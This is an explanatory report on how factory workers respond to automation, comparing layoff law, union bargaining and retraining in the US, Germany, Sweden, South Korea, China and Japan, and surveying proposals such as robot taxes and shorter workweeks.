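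The contrast matches what happened to jobs in the two countries. German manufacturing workers mostly stayed with their employers and moved to other tasks, so they could lose the dangerous part of the job and keep the rest. American workers were more likely to lose the whole job. Robots can free workers from drudgery, but workers benefit only if they then have another job or another respected way to live.

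### When other people's gains raise hope

Promises of later prosperity sometimes reassure people. The economist Albert Hirschman offered an explanation in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (1973). He imagined a driver stuck in a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane begins to move, the driver feels better, even though his own is still stopped, because he expects to move soon too. If only the other lane keeps moving, he eventually suspects foul play and may try to force his way across. Hirschman called the early hopefulness the tunnel effect.

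Claudia Senik's *When Information Dominates Comparison* (2004) used Russian surveys from 1994 to 2000 and found that people were more satisfied with their lives when others with similar qualifications and jobs earned more. In the turmoil after communism, people could see from a colleague's success what they might soon earn themselves. In stable Western European countries, researchers more often find that other people's higher pay makes workers less satisfied.

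Hirschman thought the effect depended on whether people identified with those who were getting ahead. An assembler learns much more about their own chances from watching a colleague on the same line become a robot technician than from a rise in Tesla's share price or a billionaire's prediction that work will become optional. Laid-off workers at Factory Zero saw the plant's new robots but saw no sign that anyone like them was better off.

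Workers can also quickly start demanding more when a neighbouring group makes gains. Hyundai's union, for example, pressed harder for a share of profits after the Korean chipmakers' bonuses showed how much a manufacturer could pay its staff.

An employer can therefore create more hope by retraining a few assemblers early, at better pay and where the others can see it, than by describing a prosperous future. In the plant with 60 assemblers, the first successful transfers would also help the rest judge their own chances. But the hope lasts only while the company keeps offering places. If it retrains 20 people in the first year and nobody in the second, the remaining 40 may be angrier than if it had never started.

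## What protection do law and bargaining offer now, and does it change how workers respond?

Few employment laws mention robots, so a factory worker replaced by one can usually claim only what the law gives any laid-off worker. That may be a few thousand dollars in Florida, or a year's pay for a long-serving machinist in Germany. Unions can bargain for more, though some of the most specific recent promises about automation cover hotel and port workers rather than factory workers.

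### The United States: a warning and a weekly cheque

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 full-time staff to give 60 days' written notice before closing a plant or a unit of one, if 50 or more people will lose their jobs. It also covers layoffs of at least 500 people at one site, or of 50 to 499 if they make up at least a third of the workforce there. An employer that lays off 80 of a factory's 300 workers across several departments owes them no notice under federal law, because they make up only 27% of the staff. Nor does a company owe notice if it shrinks a plant by attrition.

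An employer that breaks the rule owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. Neither the act nor Michigan state law requires severance pay, but since 2023 New Jersey has required large employers to give workers who lose their jobs in a mass layoff a week's wages for each year of service. A worker with 15 years at a New Jersey plant would get 15 weeks' pay.

Longer notice may help workers more than the American survey of displaced workers suggested. In *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency*, Jonas Cederlöf and colleagues studied a Swedish rule that gives longer notice to workers from the age of 55. Workers just over the threshold moved into better-paid jobs than those just under it.

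Unemployment insurance pays a weekly benefit, and workers don't have to prove that automation caused their layoff. Employers fund it through payroll taxes, and each state sets its own terms. In 2026 Michigan pays at most $530 a week for up to 26 weeks, or $13,780 in all. The maximum weekly benefit is 46% of the weekly wage of someone who earned $60,000 a year. Florida pays at most $275 a week for as few as 12 weeks, which comes to $3,300. GM's contract with the UAW tops up the state benefit for a limited time for permanent workers laid off from Factory Zero.

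Andrew Stettner of the Century Foundation, a think tank, says that the core unemployment insurance system covers only three in ten jobless workers. He was supporting a bill to expand the system, which is described in the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Sen. Bennet, 2025). An assembler with ten years at one plant is much more likely to qualify than that figure implies, because the jobless also include people who have just entered the labour market or have used up their weeks of benefits.

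Trade Adjustment Assistance used to pay for training, support workers' incomes for up to 130 weeks while they trained, and give people over 50 half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000. But it covered only job losses linked to foreign trade. If a company moved one line to Mexico and automated another, only workers from the line that moved could qualify. The Department of Labor has been unable to certify new groups of workers since the programme's authority lapsed on 1 July 2022.

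Studies of the programme show better results than its reputation suggests. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared workers whose applications happened to reach lenient officials with those whose applications reached strict ones. Approval raised a worker's total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, although the yearly advantage faded. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive later found in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* that people just old enough for the wage top-up returned to work sooner, and that the top-up paid for itself. A similar scheme for automation could use the same design and would need only a wider definition of who qualifies.

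### Counting layoffs and paying for them

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that they mainly aimed to improve data and support training.

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is one of the six. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced it in November 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. According to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2025), the bill would have the Department of Labor publish totals of AI-related layoffs, based on reports that major companies and federal agencies would have to file. It would leave employers to pay for the paperwork and give displaced workers nothing.

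GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. In March 2025, New York added a box to its layoff-notice form for employers to tick if automation or AI had contributed to the layoffs. Employers filed hundreds of notices in the following months, and none ticked the box. A carmaker that lays people off when sales are slow, and then installs cobots, could also honestly leave it blank.

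The training bills offer workers little more. One would give companies a tax credit for 30% of their spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A company would have to spend about $8,300 on a worker to get the full credit. The subjects include machine learning and writing instructions for chatbots, which are of limited use to someone who fits door panels, and the company would not have to keep the people it trains. Another bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require the government to study a rapid retraining programme.

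Senator Ron Wyden's bill of October 2026 would double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. At Michigan's current rate, the maximum total benefit would rise to $27,560. This trigger suits a recession, but one plant that replaced 500 people would hardly move the jobless rate, so the first workers to lose their jobs to robots could miss the extra weeks.

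All of these are still proposals. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Germany: Tesla's cameras and the works council

Employees in any German workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. In companies with more than 20 employees, managers must inform the council in good time about major changes, which by law include fundamentally new production methods. If a large enough group will lose their jobs, the council can insist on a social plan, a binding agreement on compensation, though it can't veto the automation itself. If the two sides can't agree on the plan, a conciliation board with a neutral chair sets its terms.

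The employer pays severance, often half a month's wages for each year of service, so a worker on €4,000 a month with 15 years at the plant would receive €30,000. The employer must also check whether it has another vacancy that the worker could fill, with reasonable retraining if necessary. New companies are exempt from compulsory social plans for their first four years.

Tesla's factory at Grünheide, near Berlin, is an early test of how these rights apply to humanoid robots. Tesla plans to have selected workers wear backpack-mounted cameras and to train its Optimus robot on the recordings, according to an internal message reported by the newspaper Handelsblatt and cited in *Tesla Trains Optimus to Work Like a Human at German Factory*. The message left unclear whether workers could refuse or would get extra pay. Handelsblatt also reported that Tesla had not yet discussed the project with the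 works council.

A German employer probably needs its works council's agreement before filming employees at work. The council has a say over any equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, whatever the employer means to use it for, and can ask a labour court to stop the recording until there is an agreement. Privacy law is a further obstacle, because employees' consent to filming counts only if they give it freely, which is hard to show when the request comes from their employer.

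Tesla's American employees could only complain about the sensor suits, and the company chose how to respond. The council at Grünheide could settle who wears a camera, how long Tesla keeps the footage and whether a supervisor may use it to judge anyone's speed. This right covers surveillance but not the jobs that a trained robot might later do, which would come under the rules on major changes. The council might withhold its consent to the cameras until Tesla offered concessions on jobs, but the law doesn't entitle it to that exchange.

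Tesla is hiring at Grünheide for now, but the plant's manager, André Thierig, has indicated that more automated steps could eventually reduce the number of people needed for the same output. The news article *Germany* reports that IG Metall has asked the courts to annul the council's election.

German employers want to change some of these arrangements. Volkswagen announced on 30 September 2026 that it would terminate 10 of its 13 in-house collective agreements at the end of the year, less than two years after ruling out compulsory redundancies until 2030. In Germany, the terms of a cancelled agreement usually stay in force until a new one replaces them, and neither side can normally cancel a fixed-term guarantee early. Even so, Volkswagen's workers now have to bargain again over much of what they had. The national employers' federation also published proposals in September to limit works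 councils' rights.

### Three other countries

Sweden puts more effort into finding displaced workers another job. Its job security councils are non-profits that employers and unions run together under collective agreements. The oldest began in 1974 and serves office staff in private companies, and another has covered manual workers since 2004. When a company cuts jobs, a council adviser meets the affected workers, often before they leave, and helps them apply for jobs, train or start a business.

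Employers have traditionally paid about 0.3% of their wage bill for this. For a plant with 500 workers who each earn 400,000 kronor a year, that is 600,000 kronor, or roughly $60,000. The cost is low because all employers pay and few cut jobs in any one year. To qualify, a worker generally must have worked for a minimum period at a company with a collective agreement. Such agreements cover about nine in ten Swedish employees.

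The OECD's *Back to Work: Sweden* (2015) found that more than 80% of displaced workers had a new job within a year. Many would have found one without the councils' help, and researchers have rarely isolated how much difference that help makes. Since 2022 the state has also paid experienced workers up to 80% of their wages, subject to a cap, while they study for as long as a year. This is one of the few policies that address the Leeds wool workers' question of who would feed their families while they learned another trade, but applicants have faced long queues.

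South Korea's Yellow Envelope Law, in force since March 2026, lets unions strike over business decisions that affect working conditions. Unions could already strike over pay and conditions, but courts generally treated restructuring as a matter for management alone. Under the labour ministry's guidance, unions still can't strike over an investment decision itself, but they can strike over layoffs or transfers it is likely to cause. A union may therefore have to wait until a robot plan clearly threatens jobs. Hyundai's union didn't need the new right in 2026, because it struck during ordinary wage talks.

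In China, recent rulings have made it more expensive to dismiss a worker because AI can do the job. In a case Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company had dismissed a man who collected map data by hand, arguing that a "major change in objective circumstances" had made his contract impossible to perform. The arbitrators decided that adopting AI was the company's business choice and that the dismissal was unlawful. A court in Hangzhou ruled similarly in 2026 for a man whose employer had tried to cut his pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month after AI took over much of his work.

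Ordinary severance in China is a month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful dismissal doubles it. A worker on 8,000 yuan a month with ten years' service would get 160,000 yuan (over $20,000) instead of 80,000. But neither man worked in a factory, and both were dismissed individually. A manufacturer that turned a plant into a lights-out factory could use another article of the same law, which allows mass layoffs after major technological innovation if the company still has too many workers after changing their contracts. It would have to consult the workforce 30 days ahead, notify the authorities and pay the ordinary severance. Headlines saying that Chinese companies can't replace workers with AI therefore overstate the protection.

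### What unions are asking for

The UAW has stated its aims on robots more clearly than the specific terms it wants. In a sheet prepared for lobbying Congress, the UAW (2026) calls for "shorter workweeks with no loss in pay" and "worker control over new technologies like AI". The union asks lawmakers to support named bills on pensions, health care and family leave, but none on robots or AI.

At the UAW's convention in June, its president, Shawn Fain, called on members to resist companies that use automation to make fewer people work harder. Neither Fain nor Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO set out specific plans or bargaining demands, according to the Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat*. The AFL-CIO had published principles the previous October, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for workers to have a say from research and development through to collective bargaining,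 with enforcement strong enough to deter employers.

Fain has a reason to want contract terms instead of assurances. In the Miami Herald's *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*, he compares the case for AI with the one politicians made for NAFTA in the 1990s, when they told workers that everyone would prosper and that anyone who didn't would get retraining.

The shorter week is the most concrete demand. Suppose a plant employs 100 people for 40 hours a week each, and robots cut the labour it needs from 4,000 hours a week to 3,200. The plant would then need only 80 people on a 40-hour week, but all 100 on a 32-hour week. If weekly pay stayed the same, the 32-hour week would raise hourly pay by 25%, and the employer would have no savings on wages to help pay for the robots. A 36-hour week would keep 89 people and split the gain between workers and the employer.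 The proposal would help only people who still work at the plant, not those already laid off.

Some AI companies also like the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2026 that companies should move to a 32-hour week without cutting pay, Michigan Advance (2026) reports. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) identifies possible common ground between unions and AI companies. In the car industry, the change would cost OpenAI little, since the factories would bear most of the expense.

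Smaller contracts will test the union's demands before the 2028 talks with the Detroit carmakers. UAW members at the tractor maker Deere voted against extending their contract, which runs until October 2027. Fain says in Axios' *UAW and Deere set to clash amid AI sales boom* (2026) that the offer failed to address their concerns, "especially job security". World Socialist Web Site's *Opposition mounts to 4th UAW-backed contract at Nexteer* (2026) reports that the fourth proposal put to workers at Nexteer, a steering-parts maker in Saginaw, Michigan, had no protection against layoffs, although automation and consolidation threatened 300 to 400 jobs. The site is a fierce critic of the UAW's leadership, but the missing clause is a matter of fact, and it shows that union negotiators sometimes recommend deals without a job guarantee.

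Other American unions have won specific terms. In 2023 the Culinary Union in Las Vegas got employers to agree to pay members who lose their jobs to technology $2,000 for each year of service. East coast dockworkers ratified a contract in 2025 that bans fully automated equipment and requires extra hiring when employers add semi-automated cranes. Both unions could threaten to shut down businesses that can't easily move elsewhere, whereas a parts maker with a plant in Mexico can often move work there.

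### Taxing robots and sharing their earnings

The most detailed tax proposal in Congress, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, targets AI companies. Three Democratic House members, led by Greg Casar, introduced it in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay either 2% of the value of the tokens they sell (the small units of data that AI models process) or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

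The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care, through grants to states, cities, unions and other bodies, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Displaced workers could apply for these jobs like anyone else, but would have no personal claim on the fund. On $100 billion of AI revenue, a 3% tax would raise $3 billion, enough for 37,500 jobs at $80,000 each. By comparison, American manufacturers displaced 642,000 long-serving workers over the three years covered by the latest count.

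The tax would also miss most factory automation, because using a cobot to hold a body panel doesn't involve selling tokens. Manufacturers would pay only in some cases, such as when they ran a freely available AI model themselves to reduce their workforce costs.

A robot tax would target factories better, though it would be harder to define. Bill Gates, quoted by Osmonbekov, supports taxing both robots and tokens because the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at only about 5%. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) that the best tax on robots would be between 1% and 3.7% of their value. On a $100,000 robot, that is at most $3,700,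 which is too little to compensate even one worker.

Proposals to share ownership would reach more people. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with Americans receiving shares in the companies. If the three were worth $2 trillion together, half would come to about $2,900 per person, and a 4% return on that would be less than $120 a year. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would pay its returns directly to citizens. Either could become valuable if AI companies came to earn a large part of national income, but a laid-off assembler would get the same as everyone else.

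| Proposal or contract | Who pays | Who qualifies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-hour week (UAW) | Employers | People still employed | 25% more per hour, if output per hour doesn't rise |
| Technology severance (Las Vegas hotels) | Employers | Union members who lose their jobs to technology | $2,000 per year of service |
| AI training credit | Taxpayers | Employers that train staff | Up to $2,500 per employee a year |
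| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Large AI companies | People hired into the new jobs | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment |
| Sanders' wealth fund | Three AI companies | Americans generally | Half of each company, once |

### Does protection make workers accept robots?

Nissan made one of the earliest formal promises about robots. In March 1983 the Japanese carmaker agreed to consult its union before introducing new machines, and not to dismiss members, demote them or cut their pay because of the machines. It also agreed to train people for other work. The job guarantee did not cover losses from other causes.

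Japanese carmakers, including Nissan, kept installing robots quickly and met little open resistance. Nissan's union had cooperated with automation for years before the 1983 agreement, so the agreement can't have created that attitude. Large Japanese employers already avoided dismissing regular staff, and the car industry was growing, so Nissan could usually find a welder another post. The agreement may still have kept workers' confidence from slipping as the number of robots grew. Nissan announced 21,000 job cuts in 1999 because of debt and weak sales, which the agreement didn't cover.

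Sweden is the usual modern example. In a 2017 European Commission survey, about 80% of Swedes viewed robots and AI positively, compared with 61% across the European Union. Peter Goodman's *The Robots Are Coming, and Sweden Is Fine* (2017), in the New York Times, contrasted this with the 72% of Americans who told Pew they were worried about a future in which machines do many human jobs. But the two polls asked different questions. A person can like robots and still worry about that future, so the gap between the countries is probably smaller than it looks.

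Ylva Johansson, then Sweden's employment minister, described the country's approach when she told Goodman, "We won't protect jobs. But we will protect workers." A miner who drove a loader by remote control felt calm because, he said, the mine had so many jobs that the company would find him another. He was relying on a prosperous employer as much as on the Swedish system.

A tight national labour market is a less convincing explanation, because nearly 7% of Swedes were unemployed in 2017, a higher rate than in Germany or Britain. General trust is a stronger explanation, since about six in ten Swedes say most people can be trusted, against fewer than four in ten Americans, and in the MIT survey, trusting people were more positive about automation. Trust and protection may also reinforce each other, because someone whose neighbours got help after a closure has better reason to believe the next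 promise. This makes the two very hard to separate with national polls.

The MIT survey's job-security scores offer another rough check on whether legal protection changes how workers respond. Three of the four lowest scores came from Australia, Britain and the United States, where employers can dismiss people fairly easily. But the other came from Japan, where large firms offer unusually secure jobs, and nine countries are too few to settle the question.

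*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023), by Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini, uses a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with a works council or similar body were more likely to use robots than others of similar size in the same industry and country. An earlier version of the research found no sign that more strikes explained the difference.

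Successful firms might simply be more likely to have both robots and a works council. To test this, Belloc and colleagues compared workplaces just above and just below the size at which laws give employees stronger representation. These workplaces should otherwise be similar, and the comparison also linked representation to more advanced technology. This makes it less likely that firms' success explains the link near the threshold, but less is known about the giant plants most likely to become lights-out factories.

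Evidence from Germany is mixed. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes asked in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2019) whether councils slow new technology. Workplaces with a council had less digital equipment on average, but councils were associated with more of it where many employees did physically demanding work. One would expect this pattern if representatives judged each technology by its effect on their members, and so welcomed a robot that lifts gearboxes more readily than software that counts keystrokes.

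Giorgio Presidente's *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (2023) argues that employers buy robots partly because organised workers can demand a larger share of the returns on an expensive plant. Employers therefore gain more from needing fewer workers where those workers have more bargaining power. If this is the main reason robots are more common where workers are organised, representation speeds up automation without making workers happier about it.

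South Korea makes it difficult to dismiss permanent staff and has more robots per factory worker than any other country, yet Hyundai's union struck over robots that had not arrived. Amazon's warehouse workers, who have far less protection, did not. Protection reduces what workers stand to lose, but it also makes it safer to object. Whether workers reach an agreement that allows the machines is therefore a better measure of acceptance than the number of strikes. Well-protected workers at Hyundai, Volkswagen and Nissan all eventually settled with their employers.

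### Do guarantees slow investment?

Employers object that promises like these cost money their competitors don't have to spend. In the Miami Herald's *Automakers and workers face existential fight over robots, future*, Sam Fiorani of the research firm AutoForecast Solutions says that a carmaker that holds back on automation gives its rivals an advantage. Before South Korea widened the right to strike, the European chamber of commerce there warned that foreign companies might leave.

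The cost of a job guarantee depends on how quickly workers leave on their own. Take a plant of 500 that loses 8% of its workers a year. If robots make 40 people surplus, attrition absorbs them within a year, and the guarantee costs about six months' wages for each of them. If the plant is almost fully automated and needs only 100 people, attrition alone would take 19 years to shrink the workforce that far. A guarantee that is cheap when a company adds a few cobots could therefore make a lights-out conversion unprofitable, unless the company can move people to other plants or offers generous early retirement.

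Research on whether worker protection reduces investment gives conflicting answers. Barry Hirsch's review *What Do Unions Do for Economic Performance?* (2004) found that unionised American companies tended to invest less than comparable non-union ones. But *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), by David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler, found that manufacturers used more capital per worker when American states made it harder to dismiss people unfairly. Those manufacturers also produced less from a given amount of labour and capital, and fewer new firms opened.

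*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, examined a German reform that ended compulsory worker seats on the boards of some new companies. It found that firms that still had to reserve seats for workers built up more capital than those that did not. However, a board seat is a much weaker protection than a promise never to lay anyone off, and none of these studies examined a job guarantee at a plant about to automate most of its work.
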